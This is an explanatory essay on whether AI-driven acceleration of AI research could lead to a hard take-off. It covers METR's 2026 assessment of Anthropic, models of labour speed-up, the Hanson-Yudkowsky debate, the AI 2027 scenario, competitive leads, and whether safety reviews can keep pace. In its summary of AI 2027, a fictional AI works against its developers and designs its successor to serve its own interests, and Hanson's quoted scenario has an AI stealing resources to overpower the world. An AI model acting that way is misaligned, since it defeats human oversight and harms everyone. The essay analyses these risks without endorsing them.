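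Six months would be long enough for two large training runs and many smaller ones. The outcome would then depend mainly on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones and whether AI can take over the remaining human tasks. Nobody has measured either well. If both prove true, a take-off within months is possible. Forethought thinks the first AI able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically better systems within months, even with fixed computing power. If either proves false, the laboratory's progress would probably speed up only until it ran short of chips or people.

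The stock of chips could grow over several years. Three more years of growth at the 2022 to 2025 rate would multiply OpenAI's spending on compute by about 50. AI could also help to design better chips and automate the factories that make them. These improvements would take years of manufacturing and construction, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops other than the one in AI software may take five to 20 years. A slow take-off would still happen unless ideas got harder to find faster than all this growth could make up for, or AI remained unable to do some essential part of the work. Naam doesn't rule out a slow take-off, and still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology.

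## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

The best outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Some much larger figures, such as the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff gave in polls, describe the labour speed-up, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI's help. The labour speed-up can be far larger than the speed-up in model progress, because research also needs chips and training time.

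### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave the team free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the team saw scores for unreleased models but never asked to try those models.

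METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the score's rise since October 2025 with its rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
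| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A different assumption about how the test tasks vary in difficulty can move the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

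METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's scores before October 2025 may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a while before late 2025, so even a return to an ordinary pace would have looked like some acceleration.

In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview looked like a one-off jump, because Anthropic's next release fell back towards the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could still be read that way. Adding the newer internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting change of pace more likely.

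### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old pace. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

Little public evidence supports the 80% figure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

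The AI mostly helped people do research. On its own, it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life".

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its chips between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

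Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions also affect one of the most important findings for a hard take-off. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

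Anthropic's estimate was fairly close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was producing a large speed-up, but put it at less than 2x. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97x. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

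### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga (2026).

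By Anthropic's count, AI did 1% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Even 26% saves a modest amount of labour. If AI did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the labour speed-up would be 1.35 by Amdahl's law. The actual speed-up should be higher, because AI also helps with work that people supervise closely.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

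By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day they worked. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The typical researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. An internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help had become much quieter, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

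These figures measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much research the agents get done. An agent can spend an hour on something a person would do in ten minutes, or on something nobody needed. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but they also had many more chips. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures suggest.

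### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour speed-up

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. **The pace has doubled, mainly because of AI.** This comes from METR's assessment.
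2. **Only software has sped up.** Capability depends on both software efficiency and training compute, and compute is growing no faster than before. Software therefore has to make up the whole difference. If it supplied half of the old progress, it must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. If it supplied two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's figures.
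3. **Researchers and experiments matter equally.** In the standard formula that Cotra uses, making the researchers four times as fast only doubles software progress if they have no extra chips for experiments. Making them nine times as fast triples it. A software gain of 2 to 3 therefore needs a labour speed-up of 4 to 9.
4. **Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.** When software improves three times as fast, a laboratory gets through a year's worth of easy ideas in four months. The human workforce is growing only at about its old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary labour speed-up at about 10.

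Cotra means a literal speed-up, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less. If λ is 0.7, the illustrative value used earlier, Anthropic would need about 27 times as many researchers to match the speed-up. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would have been enough.

The result depends heavily on METR's estimate of the pace. Steps 2 and 3 amount to the formula

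labour speed-up = (1 + (p − 1)/s)²

where p is the pace that AI has brought about, as a multiple of the old one, and s is the share of the old progress that came from software. The table leaves out the last step, which would raise every figure.

| Pace due to AI (p) | Labour speed-up if s is one-half | Labour speed-up if s is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 1.8 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
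| 2 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 25 | 16 |

METR said a pace of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it, so on Cotra's assumptions the labour speed-up could be from about 2 to 25. Cotra also calls the figure of ten very uncertain.

The third step assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, is exactly 1. If it is 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, tripling software progress takes a labour speed-up of about 6 times rather than 9. If σ is 0.5, progress can't triple without more chips, because even infinitely fast researchers could only double it. The doubled pace is therefore some evidence that a shortage of chips for experiments doesn't tightly limit research. It isn't conclusive, because AI might also have helped Anthropic choose better experiments, which would have much the same effect as extra chips.

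### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the labour speed-up from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. He assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding, and that AI has sped up only that half. If coding and other work combine by the same kind of formula that Cotra uses, an eightfold increase in code multiplies a researcher's total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

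In Kwa's model, the speedup depends little on how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and planning. In the table, σ measures how well coding and other work can replace each other, and code output is eight times the old level in every row.

| σ | Speed-up on coding itself | Share of time now spent coding | Overall labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
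| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The overall speed-up is close to 2.8 whether extra code is of little use without other work or can easily replace it. In the first case, researchers cut back on coding, so an eightfold increase in code must mean that AI has made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. In the second case, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller gain in coding speed explains the eightfold increase. The figures also rule out the most pessimistic case, in which code is worthless unless other work grows in step with it. Even if coding took no time, researchers could then only double their other work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code.

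The model's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per finished task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the labour speed-up is 2.1. A colleague objected that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and half of it might have little value, which would reduce the speed-up to about 1.6. People who use coding agents often describe this second problem, saying that because code now takes so little effort, they make changes they would never have bothered to write by hand.

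Kwa settled on about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026, counting only help with coding. On Cotra's assumptions, that would make progress only 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast as before, well short of METR's estimate. Part of the gap could be because Cotra's figure is for October, by which time Anthropic had better models, and because it includes AI's help with work other than coding.

If progress did accelerate sharply in autumn 2025, the earlier code figures suggest that AI can't explain all of the acceleration, as METR also concluded. Anthropic's code output per person was only 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, which by Kwa's method is a labour speed-up of about 1.6 times. That would have raised the pace of progress by less than 20%.

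### Can researchers judge their own speed-up?

Cotra notes that a labour speed-up of 10 is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. They voted with emoji, and METR gave the answers little weight because nobody had thought very hard about them.

In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), even though they thought it had made them about 20% faster (METR, 2026). METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but its attempt to repeat the trial produced only very weak evidence of how much. It had cut the pay, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

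The error in the 2025 trial does not show that the Anthropic staff's estimate of 12 is badly wrong. Developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4, and dividing 12 by that factor still gives more than 8. But the staff have a harder comparison to make. The developers were comparing AI with their normal way of working on ordinary tasks, while the staff have to imagine doing their present job without AI, when many of them would be doing a different job.

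METR (2026) distinguishes between speed and value in its survey of people who use AI at work. Suppose AI lets a researcher make twenty charts in an hour instead of two days. The gain in speed is huge, but the gain in value is much smaller, because without AI the researcher would have made only two charts. AI can also help people take on more valuable tasks, which a simple measure of speed would miss.

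Earlier polls had the same problem. In April 2026, Anthropic took seriously a staff estimate that Mythos Preview had made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if this were a true labour speed-up, AI would have to help Anthropic as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, meetings included. The essay calls this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

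Sceptical experts have made mistakes too. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who later helped Cotra with the modelling, had expected AI to raise the pace by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### Well-defined problems and open-ended ones

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have answers that a program or an expert can check. AI is getting better at research of that kind. OpenAI found that its agents' success rate on researchers' tasks generally rose from January to July 2026, at several levels of difficulty, but it could measure this only on tasks where it could determine whether the agent had succeeded.

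Suppose a laboratory asks its AI agents to stop a model from flattering users and gives them a measure of flattery. The agents can try one method after another and keep whatever works, but people first had to notice the problem, decide that it mattered and find a way to measure it.

Brinsa points out that a researcher with a clear result can still face the harder decision of what to try next. There is less evidence about how well AI makes that decision. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that Kapoor and colleagues' agents wrote, which suggests that open-ended research was still a weakness in the models they tested.

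Bot Mutiny reports that METR is unsure how well scores on well-specified tasks reflect wider ability. If Anthropic has tuned its models to the tests, a doubled rise in the score means the rise in research ability has less than doubled. But the scores may also understate the latest improvement, because the models are getting close to the maximum on Anthropic's tests.

AI could still speed up research a great deal in a laboratory where people choose the problems and agents do most of the coding, testing and debugging. But as the agents get faster, choosing problems takes up a larger share of the total time. To go from doubling the pace of research to a hard take-off, AI would probably have to get better at choosing problems too, or run so many cheap experiments that good choices mattered less.

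### How far is a doubled pace from a hard take-off?

Suppose that getting from near-human to far superhuman AI takes as much progress as ten years at the old pace. That is only a guess, though it lies within Forethought's estimate of 6 to 16 years of progress before software reaches its limits. At twice the old pace, it would take five years, which is a soft take-off. Finishing in six months would require 20 times the old pace, so the doubled pace would have to double more than three times again. If the pace doubled once a year from now on, the ten years of progress would take two and a half years.

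Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how strong the feedback loop is. A doubled pace doesn't directly measure that strength, because a one-time improvement in tools could double the pace without making it rise any further. Cunningham and colleagues propose testing whether progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips. Anthropic is still adding both, so its current acceleration doesn't answer that question.

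They put the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity per index point, and the actual gain at about 9%. Anthropic's score used to rise by 13.6 points a year, so a doubled pace is about 27 points a year. Over 27 points, a 9% gain per point would make research about ten times as productive, and a 15% gain would make it more than 40 times as productive. To hold the doubled pace for a year with no new staff or chips, AI would therefore have to multiply its contribution by more than 40 in that year. Cotra infers a tenfold labour speed-up, which is well short of that, and most of it has built up over a year or more.

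This comparison is rough because it uses figures from before METR's assessment and treats a labour speed-up as a gain in research productivity. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of the economists behind the threshold also call their own choice of numbers very loose and a first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and chips, but find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

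Cunningham and colleagues also allow for the narrow outcome that Reed describes, in which AI gets much better at AI research but not at other valuable work. Such an AI would satisfy the third link in the classic story but might not be broadly superhuman.

Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty with data they already have. The economists most want to know how fast software efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how much each laboratory spends on staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company removed them along with other evidence.

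## Could one research group get far ahead of everyone else?

In the classic story of a hard take-off, one group gets so far ahead that no other group's AI can compete with its own. Today, other developers are at most months behind Anthropic, which cut evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping them. For one group to get far ahead now, either it has to find a powerful idea that its competitors lack, or AI research done by AI has to turn a lead of weeks or months into one of years.

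### Many small insights or a few deep ones?

Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by imagining a company, UberTool, that makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself and plans to carry on in private until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

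The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would improve one another. In 1968, his team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Few groups have been so far ahead, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

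Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. A better mouse did little to make Engelbart a better inventor, whereas an AI that improves its own software is immediately better at making the next improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, which Hanson called "lumpy design", or if past wins make the next win easier. It tends to be small if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need inputs from each other. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added a few factors, so the two mainly disagreed about which factors would matter most for AI. Hanson was reassured that farming and industry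 had many winners, even though our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. He thought the difference was mainly that information had come to leak much more easily.

Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of computer-simulated human brains. He described a "local" explosion, which he thought looked "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage. In this scenario, a small team with one AI starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in AI design, which helps it and the AI quickly find several related ones. The AI then becomes better than the rest of the world combined at innovating, at stealing resources, or at some combination of the two. It uses this ability to gather resources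 until it is more powerful than the whole world economy, all within days to months.

That is much harder than being ahead of the nearest rival, because the group has to outdo everyone else combined, including all the other AIs, while keeping its discovery secret. Hanson gave fifteen reasons to doubt that this would happen. Some are about AI. He argued that in 60 years of research, the overall design of a system had mattered only modestly, proposals for new designs were increasingly rare, and better algorithms seemed to follow better hardware. Others are about research in general, such as that most progress does not come from a few geniuses. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites support weaker claims than he makes, and Muehlhauser agreed.

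### How the two views have fared

Later events went against Hanson's point about new designs. In 2017, the year after his book came out, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design that now underlies nearly all the leading language models. It was a deep insight of the kind Yudkowsky expected. But Google published it and competitors built their own models on it, so it spread the way Hanson expected.

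Hanson was also closer to the truth about the resources AI would need. During the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. Hanson expected AI's abilities to come mostly from vast amounts of knowledge and computing power. Language models needed both, along with many small improvements in training methods. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI designs were too different for one project's improvements to be much use to another. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then settle on a standard one. AI has largely followed that pattern.

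Hanson was wrong about where the knowledge would come from, though. He admired Cyc, a database of facts about the world that people typed in by hand, and thought serious AI projects might well import its contents. He also thought it slightly more likely that simulated brains would arrive before human-designed AI. Instead, a single general method of training on ordinary text produced systems that could translate, write programs and prove theorems. This was closer to Yudkowsky's picture of one mind that is good at many things, and it came sooner than Hanson's approach would have suggested.

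Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of recent AI progress. AI experts underestimated how fast AI would advance, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it by even more. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

All this makes the setting very different from Yudkowsky's, but it doesn't settle the original dispute, which was about what happens once AI does the research. J. Storrs Hall, who has written about AI since the 2000s, commented below the extract from Hanson's book that AI would start to work, people would notice, and money and talent would pour in, as they did into aviation after the Wright brothers showed their aeroplane in Paris. This is roughly what happened, and by the time AI could do useful AI research, several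 very rich companies were competing to build it.

### A brain in a box in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes still defends the small-team scenario. He expects superintelligence to come from a fairly simple new kind of learning algorithm. His main evidence is the human brain. People worked out farming, mathematics and space travel with much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors, and without books from a more advanced civilisation to copy. So an algorithm with that sort of ability must exist, and the brain runs it on about 20 watts.

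Byrnes also expects little warning. Language models learn by imitating human writing, so even the early ones were somewhat useful, and each new version was a bit more useful. An AI that had to work everything out for itself would compare badly with existing language models until it was very good at working things out. Byrnes thinks it would then need only a little more work, and not much compute, to become superintelligent. A small team could do that work before any large company saw a reason to copy its approach.

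Byrnes says nearly everyone else in AI safety expects a smoother path from today's models. One common reply is that researchers usually achieve something new with a lot of compute first and learn to do it with less later. On that view, even if a superhuman AI could eventually run on a gaming computer, the first one would come from a company with a data centre. Another reply is that people had reason to expect enormous investment before the decisive discovery if they believed the gradual story, but not if they believed the basement story. Neither reply requires language models to reach superintelligence, since a new kind of algorithm could replace them and still go through several expensive, mediocre versions.

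The large companies would also be well placed to catch up, since they could put thousands of researchers and AI agents on the little work that remained. Byrnes's small team would therefore stay ahead only as long as the large companies ignored its results. They might ignore them for some time, since most AI researchers dismissed neural networks for decades. But companies with more AI labour can test more unfashionable ideas.

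### A take-off inside one company

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) sets the scenario in a big company instead of a basement. It came out in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The main author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains its AIs mainly to speed up AI research. Its competitors start out three to nine months behind.

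| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | What it can do | Algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems but needs close management | 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Designs and runs experiments almost as well as the top experts | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Beats the best human programmers, with 200,000 copies at work | 4 times |
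| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Beats every human AI researcher, with 300,000 copies at work | 50 times |

In November, Agent-4 finishes designing Agent-5, and by December OpenBrain has an AI that is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The rise from superhuman programmer to superintelligence takes nine months, which is a hard take-off. The multiples in the table cover only algorithms, which supplied about half of the earlier progress. The stock of chips grows at its usual rate, so in June, when algorithms improve ten times as fast, AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast.

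In the fictional scenario AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain gets ahead partly by keeping its best models, including Agent-2, to itself. By July its American competitors have only just approached the level OpenBrain reached in January. They ask the government for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the president's support.

China's leading company, which the story calls DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. They copy its weights in pieces from about 25 servers, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The theft closes most of the gap, but the gap then widens again. OpenBrain has about 20% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, and by August DeepCent is working at only half OpenBrain's pace.

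In September, OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Some of them want to stop using it, but DeepCent is only two months behind, and the company's leaders fear that a pause would give China the lead. The scenario then has two endings. In the first, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. In the second, the company slows down and people stay in control. In the story, OpenBrain's lead leaves everybody else dependent on its choices, but is so small that the company feels it can't take the time to be careful.

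### How the scenario compares with events

Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. Their own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), compared the first part of the story with what happened.

| | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
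| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead over other American companies, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

On the measures it could quantify, the AI Futures Project found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If progress continued at that rate, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would instead happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had worked on a more cautious version of the timeline, looked back after a year and found many of the specific predictions "scarily close to our reality".

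By November 2026, one important measure was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's assessment that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the scenario. Several of them also wrote *AI 2027*, and they have since brought their forecasts forward. Their result is compatible with the earlier review because that review covered many measures in 2025, while theirs covers one company in autumn 2026 and is subject to all the uncertainty in METR's figures.

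The race between companies has been closer than the scenario assumed. One reader of the review doubted that any company still led overall, since each was ahead at something different. OpenBrain's lead matters most in 2027, after AI has taken over the programming, so the closer race doesn't refute the central prediction. But a real company would enter that period with a smaller lead than OpenBrain had.

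### How a small lead becomes a large one

Suppose one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI becomes good enough to speed up the company's progress tenfold. In the next four months, the company makes 40 months of progress at the old pace while the rival makes four. The lead is then 4 + 40 − 4 = 40 months, which is how long the rival would need, at its old pace, to reach the point where the company already is.

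However, the rival has now reached the level at which the leader sped up. If its own AI also makes it ten times as fast, the rival will reach each later level four months after the leader did. The leader will still be four months ahead, but that lead will equal the progress AI used to make in 40 months.

Suppose the leading group speeds up when its AI reaches a certain level, while its rival keeps to the old pace until it reaches the same level. At that point, the gap between them, measured in months of progress at the old pace, is the original lead in months multiplied by how many times faster the leader now moves.

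| Original lead | Leader 2 times as fast | Leader 10 times as fast | Leader 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 10 months | 50 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 20 months | 100 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 40 months | 200 months |

When progress is about twice as fast as it used to be, roughly as it is today, a lead of one or two months stays fairly small. At 50 times the old pace, a one-month lead equals over four years of progress at the old pace.

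A lead of 40 months could also meet part of Hanson's standard, which is to outdo the rest of the world combined. Suppose the leader, like OpenBrain, has a fifth of the world's AI chips. With equally good software, it could run a quarter as much AI labour as everyone else put together. At Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year, 40 months of progress would multiply each chip's output by about 21, so the leader could run about five times as much AI labour as everyone else. With a two-month lead and a doubled pace, it could run only about a third as much as everyone else. These figures measure only how much thinking the chips could do, and everyone else would still own nearly all of the world's factories, money and weapons.

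The lead would be smaller if the rival were also speeding up during those first four months. At five times the old pace, the rival would make 20 months of progress instead of four, leaving the leader 24 months ahead. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on how similar the competitors are when the acceleration starts and how much they can learn from each other.

### How far behind are the others?

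Open-weight models, which anybody can download, provide the best public evidence of roughly how far the most advanced companies are ahead of everybody else. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

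Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones in September, both on Epoch AI's index and by the length of task that models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, so if both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, and a four-month lag is shorter than the six months in *AI 2027*'s scenario for DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, in mid-2026.

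Such comparisons depend on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the gap over several years with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. They add that a model can copy a new method without being very useful in practice. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. But according to Cloutier and colleagues, nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and it was mid-2026 before open models could do much of the coding work that made Anthropic rich.

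The published lags also leave out models that companies have not released. METR's estimate for Anthropic included such models, so the gap between the best AI inside a company and the best AI anyone can download is larger than the public scores indicate. If a company stopped releasing its best models, outsiders could think its lead was shrinking when it was growing.

### What closes the gap, and what widens it

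Information leaks from AI companies all the time, as Hanson expected. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of their most valuable secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. But most of the ways competitors catch up today would work less well if AI made the leader's research much faster.

| How competitors catch up | What could change if the leader's research became ten times as fast |
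|---|---|
| Hiring the leader's staff | AI does more of the research, so each person who leaves understands less of it |
| Reading published work | A method published after three months is already 30 months out of date at the old pace |
| Training on the answers of the leader's models | Becomes impossible if the leader uses its best models only internally |
| Stealing the weights | Closes the gap at once, but it reopens if the thief has fewer chips |
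| Using their own AI for research | Keeps the delay in calendar time from growing, but not the gap in ability |

How much a theft helps a rival depends on what the rival can do with what it stole. In August 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, OpenBrain is improving its algorithms at 25 times the old pace and DeepCent at ten times. The gap grows by 15 months of old-pace progress every month, even though DeepCent started from a stolen copy of a recent OpenBrain model. A thief with as many chips as its victim would not fall further behind in this way. Stealing the training recipe could be more useful in the long run than stealing one model, because the thief could use it to train more models. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the recipe and maybe even the weights.

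Chips are the hardest advantage to copy. A company with better AI earns more money, buys more chips, and can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought this kind of cumulative advantage would widen gaps. Governments could widen them further. In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a plan to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%.

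Governments could also close gaps by making companies share safety-critical information or by slowing the leader down. But officials would have to know that one company was pulling ahead, and in the scenario only a few people in the company and the government know what its best models can do. If progress were ten times as fast as before, a government that took three months to find out and act would be behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress.

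## Could human oversight keep up?

The fifth link in the classic story is that people can no longer see what an AI is doing, judge it and stop it in time. This could happen simply because the checks take as long as ever while the AI improves faster. Suppose a company spends 60 days on a safety review of its best model. At the old pace, it makes two months of progress during the review. At twice that pace, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, it makes what used to be four months of progress, and at ten times the old pace, 20 months.

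A 60-day review of a model is out of date before it ends if the company finishes a substantially better model in the meantime. Suppose a substantially better model takes six months to build at the old pace. At three times that pace, it takes two months, so the review ends just as the next model arrives. At any higher pace, the company replaces the model before the review ends. If four months of progress were enough to matter, this would happen at anything above twice the old pace.

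This assumes that development continues during the review. If the company stops work until each review ends, no review is out of date, but the reviews limit how fast the company can develop its AI.

| Pace without waiting, as a multiple of the old pace | Old-pace progress during a 60-day review | Time to build the next model | Pace if development waits for each review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 6 months | 0.75 |
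| 2 | 4 months | 3 months | 1.2 |
| 3 | 6 months | 2 months | 1.5 |
| 10 | 20 months | 18 days | 2.3 |
| 50 | 100 months | Under 4 days | 2.8 |

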